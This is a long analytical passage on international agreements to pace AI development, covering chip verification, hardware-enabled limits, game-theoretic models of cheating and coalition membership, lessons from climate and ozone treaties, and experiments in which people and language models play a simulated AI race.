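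Random sampling catches large violations better than small ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing one in every 1,000 new chips in great detail. This would have a 63% chance of catching a manufacturer that had tampered with 1,000 chips, but by the same formula only a 5% chance if it had tampered with 50. Small violations can still matter because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a frontier model, even though 50 chips are far too few to train one.

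Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect much less progress in verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret. Their forecast already assumes that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small data centres. Baker and colleagues also think reliable verification is possible, but warn that cheats could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers solve the open problems. Both studies assess designs, many of which nobody has yet built or tested against realistic attacks.

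### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which verification makes a long slowdown possible. The United States and China declare their computing power, pause new training runs and move their chips into data centres that each side can audit. They then let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause again in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

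*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the project's estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That timeline depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, the hidden 1.5% could do after about six years what all the world's chips could do at the start. Eventually a few scattered machines would be enough for the same capability, and counting chips would no longer verify restraint.

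Some proposals therefore regulate research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But a new algorithm may begin as an idea in one person's head, so a verifier would have to rely largely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering.

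Plan A would instead require companies to publish their algorithms so that governments and outside researchers could object to dangerous ones. It would keep the trained models secret because a covert project could use them, but such a project could also use the published algorithms. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a critic proposed restricting publication and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

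Alexander says that the technology for monitoring the audited data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The one or two years of preparation may therefore not have begun.

### The transparency dilemma

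Even inspection that works perfectly can give a state reason to refuse an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They see this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, which would help an enemy destroy them. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn its weak points, its military uses or its developer's algorithms.

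Suppose the two developers can be fined at most 4 for racing, and the enforcer never fines an honest developer. The inspector then has to catch at least half of all cheats to cancel the gain of 2 from cheating. If every ten percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 0.5 to each developer, adequate inspection lowers each developer's payoff from mutual restraint by 2.5. Both join, because the remaining 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 is more than the 3 they get from mutual racing. If the exposed secrets are worth 0.7 instead, each developer loses 3.5 and keeps only 2.5, so both refuse. Weaker inspection would expose less but would no longer deter cheating.

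The dilemma eases if inspectors can check compliance without seeing the secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. It would run the agreed checks on confidential models and code, and release only the results. The parties would still have to trust the equipment, and Friedman adds that they would have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Plan A reduces the problem by making research public, but the leader would lose the most because it has the most valuable secrets.

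### An agreement with a clock

A state that discovers cheating also needs enough time to respond. Its response window is the period after a secret advance begins in which it can still do so. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this window can shrink during a pause, even if neither side cheats.

In Gan's model, one state leads in AI and a follower is six months behind. They consider pausing capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. The follower normally advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, and learning supplies 81% of its initial progress. Learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows. If only the leader pauses, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

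The pause freezes both states' AI capabilities, but their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it could double every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins with the same models but more computing power. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in.

Gan models two states' choice to pause or advance as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state receives 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances and is not detected, it receives 3.2 and the other receives 0.6. These payoffs assume that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. They also include assumed values for surviving, controlling the technology and avoiding the cost of development.

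Both states pay for monitoring that would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m times per month. The chance of discovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the rival discovers it in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. This corresponds to only a 32% chance of timely discovery.

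The states must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Monitoring at rate m costs each state 27m, so m can be at most 0.0556. The shortest window in which they would buy enough monitoring is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Within the limit of 1.5? |
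|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The window for discovering cheating shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. In the earlier model of repeated play, rivals had a fixed number of periods to discover cheating, whereas here the window gets shorter every month.

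| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Two months to restart after discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

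Matched safety research means the follower does as much safety work as the leader while both comply. Gan estimates that this reduces the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both states are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but can catch up in 4.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two states could begin an agreement.

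The dates come from an invented scenario and do not estimate how long a real treaty would last. Gan had no evidence for the payoffs and chose both them and the cost of monitoring as illustrations. The results change greatly when Gan uses the risks from the model's own simulations, in which racing from the start causes a catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart it is not credible until safety research has made racing less deadly. Cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a less dangerous scenario, where full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk, cooperation is possible only until month 0.1.

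The shrinking window is a more robust result. It appeared in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with, although it depends on the assumption that computing power keeps growing during the pause. It matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, because in Gan's main scenario a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final level of capability after the leader does.

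At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a state that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% at the start of the pause would require a monitoring cost of about 5.2 for each state, more than three times the most it would accept. The model also leaves out false alarms, and its monitoring cost covers resources but not exposed secrets, which in a real agreement could push the total cost above that limit from the first day.

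### What happens after a violation

In Gan's model, a state that has been cheated restarts its own programme because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. That response is reasonable if the evidence of cheating is certain. But if all states were honest and there were still a 10% chance each year of a false alarm that restarted the race, a five-year pause would have a 59% chance of lasting.

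An agreement could therefore treat an alarm as grounds for a closer inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a party's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. But the inspection would use up part of the response window, and in Gan's example a two-month delay ends cooperation eight months earlier.

Sanctions may also work too slowly, since a ban on selling chips to the cheater wouldn't affect the chips it already has. In Gan's calibration, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3, while halving what it learns from the leader lengthens that time to 14.9. Better protection of algorithms might therefore help more than an embargo.

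*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains how the plan deals with the accumulated computing power. China and the United States would each build new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep them out of the other's hands, which the AI Futures Project calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". If this arrangement failed, the pause would have left the world with far more computing power for the next race, a danger that *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares to dry tinder.

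States could also threaten to sabotage a dangerous project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers may soon deter each other this way, for example with the threat of cyberattacks, and call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They say they are describing incentives that states already have, not advocating attacks. Sabotage needs no treaty, so a state cannot escape the threat by refusing to sign one.

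*Against racing to AGI* regards deterrence through threats of sabotage as promising, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive victory seems imminent, but raises several objections. Sabotage could lead to war, and it would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. States would also still need verification, because they can't attack a project they haven't found and a false alarm could start a war rather than a race.

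### Building the limits into hardware

Under all of these arrangements, a party can break the rules before it faces any consequences. Chips could instead prevent forbidden jobs from running. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a separate processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In a verification-only agreement, this processor would report what the chip had done. In an agreement with built-in limits, it would also block work that broke the rules.

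Under verification, either developer can still get the payoff of 8 from racing alone until someone discovers the cheating. A working limit removes that option on every chip it covers, so nobody has to notice a violation in time or decide whether to punish it. This would be especially valuable late in a pause, when Gan's response window is short.

However, each side would have to trust a device that can shut down its own computers. A hidden flaw could let a rival escape the limits, or disable an entire country's AI systems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests fitting two processors to each chip, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. In its illustration, this duplication raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.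 But if every party can veto changes to the rules, a party that benefits from an outdated limit can block a stricter one after algorithms improve.

Built-in limits would also need inspectors, to prevent tampering and look for chips without the device. States would have to manage the large stock of existing chips until they were replaced. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. This can limit new supplies sooner than redesigning every chip could, but someone still has to check what licensed users do with their chips. An agreement reached in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on inspections, informants and intelligence, and add hardware limits as data centres replaced their chips.

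## Getting every rival to join

Inspections and hardware limits bind only the developers that accept them. A developer that stays outside a pacing agreement avoids its burdens but still benefits from the members' restraint. The agreement is therefore itself a public good, and each developer would like the others to provide it.

### The third developer

With only two developers, refusing to join leads back to mutual racing, but with three it need not. Suppose racing still raises a developer's own payoff by 2, but each rival that races now lowers its payoff by 2.5 instead of 5. As before, each gets 6 if all pace and 3 if all race. If two pace and one races, the two that pace get 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 each and the one that races gets 6 + 2 = 8.

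Developers A and B agree to pace and threaten to race unless C joins. If C refuses, A and B each get 3 by racing and 3.5 by continuing to pace, so the threat is not credible. C therefore stays outside and gets 8 instead of 6. A and B still have a reason to stay in, because if either left, the other would race too and both would drop to 3. But each developer would prefer to be the one outside, so all three may put off signing.

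C would join if racing were more tempting. If racing gained each developer 3 instead of 2, each would get 4 when all three raced, so A and B would race rather than pace without C for 3.5. C would then get 6 by joining and 4 by staying out. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to join when the agreement would collapse without it than when the others would carry on.

A penalty on outsiders can also get C to join. With the original temptation gain of 2, a penalty of at least 2 reduces C's payoff outside to 6 or less, so C does at least as well by joining. But if punishing C would leave A and B worse off than not punishing it, this threat isn't credible either.

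### Why large agreements achieve little

The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. In the table below, each developer still loses 5 when everyone races, with each rival causing an equal share of the loss. The stable agreement is the smallest group whose members do better by pacing together than by racing.

| Developers | Members of the stable agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
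|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | no outsiders |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.22 | 5.78 |
| 100 | 41 | 3.02 | 5.07 |

With 100 developers, the members get barely more than the 3 they would get if everyone raced, and the outsiders get nearly all of the benefit.

Barrett (1994) reached a more pessimistic result in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One model determines a treaty's membership and terms together, and the other treats the treaty as a repeated game whose players can renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty can achieve little more than the countries would achieve without cooperating.

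Nordhaus (2015) explains in *Climate Clubs* why climate treaties do worse than the table suggests. Countries can choose how much to cut their emissions, and a larger group agrees on deeper cuts because it counts the harm to more members. Deeper cuts make leaving more attractive. In a simple model with identical countries, stable groups have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Ten countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price, compared with a tenth if there were no agreements.

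Repeated interaction does less to sustain cooperation among three or more players than between two. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that once players can renegotiate, the folk theorem no longer guarantees that groups of three or more can sustain full cooperation. Patient players may have no punishment they would actually carry out. Cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riding then takes a severe penalty, and severe penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them.

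Countries can also free ride within a treaty they have all signed, by agreeing to do very little. By 2008 nearly every country had joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and all the members complied, but the convention did not require them to reduce their emissions.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions and achieved much less. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) attributes part of the difference to the treaties' terms.

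The Montreal Protocol bans trade between members and non-members in the harmful chemicals and in products that contain them. A country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. The threat was credible because, without a ban, production would have moved to non-members, taking business from members and undoing their efforts. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to get countries to join.

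The treaty also made joining cheaper. From 1990, rich members paid poorer members' costs of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett adds that these payments made it fairer to threaten countries that had little interest in the ozone layer. Substitutes for the chemicals were affordable, and the companies best placed to sell them were those that made the old ones, so the treaty gave these companies a new market to replace the one it closed.

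The treaty took effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a country that ratified early did not have to act alone.

These terms worked in favourable circumstances. Ozone loss threatened every country with more deaths from skin cancer, and preventing it cost little by comparison. The case shows that the combination can work, but not how much each part contributed.

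Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and developing countries joined without having to limit their emissions. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and its emissions in 2005 were already 29% below that. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one. Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target in 2005, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2011.

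Canada's exit shows how the participation constraint can undermine the incentive constraint, because a penalty for cheating does not deter a member that can leave without penalty. Barrett argues that a treaty that deters countries from leaving can also deter cheating with no extra burden, since a member can gain no more by cheating than by acting as an outsider would. This holds only if the other members notice the cheating. An AI developer that signed a pacing agreement and cheated would do so in secret, unlike one that refused to sign and raced openly, so the agreement would need verification as well as a penalty for staying out.

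### Entry thresholds

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until enough parties have joined, as in an assurance contract. If a pacing agreement needs all three developers, C gets 6 by signing and 3 by refusing. But as in the earlier ten-person example, the others would gain by going ahead without whoever refuses. If C refuses, the other two can pace as a pair and get 3.5 each. If C expects them to do this, it has no reason to sign.

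A lower threshold avoids this problem if the agreement also penalises outsiders. Suppose the agreement takes effect once two developers have signed, and each member then imposes a loss of 1.25 on any outsider. C's payoffs are as follows.

| | C signs | C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rival signs | 3 | 3 |
| One rival signs | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both rivals sign | 6 | 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 |

C never does worse by signing, whatever its rivals do. Both the penalty and the threshold are necessary. Without the penalty, C would get 8 by refusing once both rivals had signed. Without the threshold, a developer that signed first would have to pace alone for a payoff of 1, so all three refusing would be another equilibrium. Barrett makes a similar point about trade sanctions, which can turn the decision to join a treaty into a coordination game, where each country wants to join if enough others do.

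High thresholds give bargaining power to the last countries to join. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia. Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorbed, and the other countries agreed. Barrett concludes that this concession increased participation but weakened the treaty, and that the entry condition had little effect on countries' behaviour.

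### Climate clubs and border charges

Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon went into making the goods.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a 15-region model of the world economy. In the model, each region joins only if doing so serves its own economic interest.

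| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four tested | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | About 2% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that the other high-income countries have formed with a $25 carbon price. If the club has no tariff on imports from non-members, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, mostly because it can then charge the tariff on imports from countries still outside.

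Even a 10% tariff does not bring every region into a club with a $100 carbon price. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. A pacing agreement would have the same problem if AI became more valuable while the penalty for staying out did not grow.

In the model, small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so the threat to use them is credible. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and a trade war would change this result. Nordhaus would amend trade law to allow these tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but countries would have to agree to the amendments first.

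The European Union has chosen a narrower measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Nordhaus finds that such charges do little to increase participation because they affect few goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on electricity imports would hardly affect its coal-fired power plants. Barrett likewise argues that border charges stop production from moving abroad but do not end free riding.

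The evidence so far is thin because the European charge applies to imports only from January 2026, and importers cannot start buying the certificates to pay it until February 2027. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government can collect that money itself by introducing its own price. In 2025 Turkey passed a law to create a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. The European charge may have encouraged both, though each country also had other reasons. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization that year.

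### One commitment for everyone

Governments also have to decide what to negotiate. At Kyoto they sought a separate limit for each industrialised country, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target. Some economists recommend a single commitment for all countries, such as a minimum carbon price.

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared these approaches in an experiment in Munich. The four people in each group had different amounts of money and benefited differently from a common project. Each person chose whether to join a three-minute negotiation. In one version, a computer enforced people's commitments, and in another, people could break them. The table gives contributions as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group.

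| What the group negotiated | Joined the talks (enforced version) | Contributions, enforced | Contributions, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own commitment | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each, approved unanimously | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| The same minimum for all, set by the lowest proposal | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum produced higher contributions even without enforcement than the other two methods did with it.

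It works because nobody can end up committed to more than they proposed, and raising the lowest proposal commits everyone else to more as well. Suppose the three developers can slow down by degrees and negotiate a common slowdown this way. If the developer with the lowest proposal raises it from half of the full slowdown to all of it, it gives up 1 and gains 2.5 from its rivals' additional restraint. Without the common rule, it would give up 1 and gain no additional restraint from its rivals.

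Negotiations over separate amounts usually failed because people could not agree on who should contribute more. Only 43% ended in agreement, but those agreements averaged 87% of the best amount. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four people identical, separate amounts worked as well as the common minimum, with contributions of 58% and 57%. A common minimum therefore helps mainly by avoiding an argument over how to share the burden.

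AI developers differ widely, so they might benefit from a common rule, but they would probably argue about which one. A common ceiling on capability would stop the leader and let the others catch up, while a common speed limit would preserve the leader's advantage. In the experiment, the researchers chose the rule. The groups were also small, and in a large group one reluctant member could lower everybody's commitment. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest that the main powers start with a climate club and bring in other countries later.

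### When each party's stake is private

In the opening section's example of a sale, some worthwhile trades failed because valuations were private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result in 1983. Under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that a buyer and a seller trade whenever both would benefit.

Suppose A wants to pay B to pace. B's gain from racing and A's loss from it are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, and each developer knows only its own figure. A deal is worthwhile whenever A's loss exceeds B's gain. As in the sale, both have a reason to misstate their figures. Under the best procedure, they make a deal only if the loss exceeds the gain by at least 2.5. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still secures 84% of the possible benefit.

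The theorem assumes that both sides can walk away, that nobody else contributes money, and that the range of A's possible losses overlaps the range of B's possible gains, so a deal might not be worthwhile. If everyone knows that A loses at most 4 and B gains at least 5, a fixed payment of 4.5 from B to A always leaves both better off.

The problem can become much worse in large groups. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when a public project needs everyone's voluntary consent, its chance of success tends to zero as the group grows. Suppose a project costs 1.5 per person, and each of 10,000 people is equally likely to value it at 1 or 3. Together they almost certainly value it at about 20,000, well above the cost of 15,000. But one person's answer hardly ever decides whether the project goes ahead, so someone who values it at 3 will claim to value it at 1 if that means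 paying less. The organiser can therefore charge little more than 1 each, which raises only about 10,000.

This result also assumes voluntary participation, private valuations that are independent of each other, and no outside money. Real institutions avoid it by relaxing at least one of these assumptions.

- Coercion: a government can tax people who would rather not pay. The Montreal Protocol left countries free to refuse, but its trade ban made refusal costly.
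- Outside money: a sponsor can make up the shortfall. To secure every worthwhile deal between A and B, it would have to add as much on average as the deals are worth to them. A government might still find this worthwhile if racing also endangers the public.
- Known stakes: audits and market data can narrow the range of plausible claims. If every one of the 10,000 people is known to value the project at 2 or more, an equal charge of 1.5 pays for it, and nobody has a reason to refuse.

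Frontier AI has few leading developers, so the theorem for large groups matters less to an agreement among them. The theorem for two parties still applies, because only a developer itself knows how much it expects to gain from racing.

### Leading developers, followers and open models

An agreement among a few leading developers has a good chance of keeping its members if each knows that the others would stop limiting their pace if it left. Gan's model of a pause has only two countries, so if either refuses, the result is a race, and neither can benefit from staying out while the other holds back. If a third country could develop advanced AI, it might do better by letting the other two pause without it.

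How much an outsider matters depends on whether the leaders can protect the world from it. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, to 27% if both do, and to 7% if both pause for two years. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its development, for example because it then intervenes to stop the other. If the follower still has to go through its own dangerous period, the risk after a two-year pause by both is 79%. Safe development by the leaders then achieves little unless the follower is careful too.

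The leaders could slow down without stopping. In Gan's example, a leader racing at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research. It can reduce that to about 0.9% without the follower ever overtaking it, but at 0.5% the follower passes it after about 20 months. The leader can slow down this much because the follower depends heavily on learning from it and is slow on its own. With a stronger outsider, the leaders could slow down much less.

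Followers may also gain more from staying out than the leaders would. While the leaders pace, an outsider can win their customers, investors and researchers. If this means the outsider gains 4 from racing instead of 2, the penalty has to be at least 4. Losing customers, investors and researchers also makes it harder for the leaders to keep pacing.

Countries that belong to an agreement could refuse to buy AI services from developers outside it. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this would keep business with the members, which makes the threat to do so more credible. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, but their own chip makers would lose sales. As Montreal did, they could combine the threat with an offer, such as computing power or access to the leading developers' models for any developer that joins.

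A ban on buying services has less effect on developers that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such a developer may earn little from the sales the ban would stop, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. Many other outsiders can also build on a single release. Restricting the chips needed to train the next model would be more effective, but it would have to happen before the release.

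The leaders can start pacing without every follower. If C is so far behind that its racing reduces each leader's payoff by only 0.5, A and B get 5.5 each by pacing without it. As C catches up, that payoff falls towards 3.5, and C becomes harder to penalise because it depends less on their technology. A and B would therefore do better to set the terms for joining, and the penalty for refusing, while C is still behind.

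## How people and language models behave in experimental races and dilemmas

Most of the conditions derived so far assume that each party works out what is in its interest and acts on it. Researchers have recently tested this assumption in experiments that resemble an AI race, with people and language models as players. The results for language models bear directly on AI agents that will bargain and compete on behalf of their users, but they are much weaker evidence about the companies that build those agents.

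### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. A safe round moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe round by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

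The winner, but not the loser, also risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If each player had to be either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, their expected totals would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
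|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which a player does better by being safe only if its rival is likely enough to be safe too. The player needs to be at least 68% sure that its rival will be safe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% sure when it is 90%.

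Before collecting any data, the researchers had therefore registered a prediction that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups made the unsafe choice about 56% of the time. A second registered prediction also failed, because participants' appetite for risk, measured by their choices among gambles, did not predict how they played.

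The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results. It played unsafe more often than the other groups, at 64%, and the difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison. But 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

Players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds, which changes the equilibria. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises the expected score from 59 to 99 points. Being safe whatever the rival does is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. When the researchers allowed strategies that copy the rival's last move, the only equilibrium at 90%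 was for both players to start safe and then copy each other, while at 60% both were unsafe throughout. The theory therefore still predicts a large difference between the 60% and 90% groups, but people behaved no differently in the two.

### What predicted unsafe play

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Such exploratory results are less reliable than tests of registered predictions, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

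The strongest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (p = 0.002). In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

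The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which the participant chose unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that assumes race position always has the same effect, players who were ahead played unsafely slightly more often, but this wasn't significant either. The pattern is hard to interpret because players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

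### Penalties or reassurance

The setback resembles a penalty for winning unsafely. Raising its maximum from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, but the rival's conduct seemed to matter. If that is right, evidence that a rival is pacing could prevent more racing than a harsher penalty would.

The experiment is only weak evidence for this conclusion. The setback was not much like a fine, since it spared the loser and came only at the end of the race. People cooperated much more in the punishment experiments described earlier, where they could fine each other after every round. The experiment also didn't test reassurance, because every participant saw the rival's last move and no group could make a binding promise or hire an inspector. A proper test would compare pairs that can make such promises or hire inspectors with pairs that can't.

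Reassurance also has a limit in this game, because a player that is certain its rival will be safe to the end does best by playing unsafe once. Learning that the rival is safe therefore helps only if the player also expects the rival to respond to an unsafe move. The same expectation sustains pacing in repeated play.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same race. Each model played against a copy of itself, with 20 players at each of the three risk levels. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

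| Player | Unsafe choices | What the choices depended on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Hardly varied with the maximum risk |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Mostly the opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost always unsafe at 10% risk, almost never at 90% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No clear pattern |
| People | 56% | The opponent's last move, but only weakly |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Less unsafe as the maximum risk rose |
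| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Less unsafe as the maximum risk rose |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Less unsafe as the maximum risk rose |

Claude Opus 5 came close to doing what was best for the pair at the lowest and highest risk levels. Two copies of one model can easily coordinate on this because they tend to make the same choice. The results don't show how Claude Opus 5 would act when paired with a different model.

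On average, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues compared the players' histories with eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's histories fitted none of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A researcher who replaced a varied group of people with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety. A statistical model given the risk level, the round, the gap between the players and both players' last moves predicted people's next choices only slightly better than guessing.

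Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies, but only for the two small GPT models.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, but each figure comes from only 30 races. Adding companies also changes the rewards, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more rivals. The companies share a fixed sum in each round, so if all of them play safe, each gains 1 point per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. With no added instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

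A language model can also give a valid answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the race. Most of those models are probably better at arithmetic, but their choices alone don't prove that they understood the consequences.

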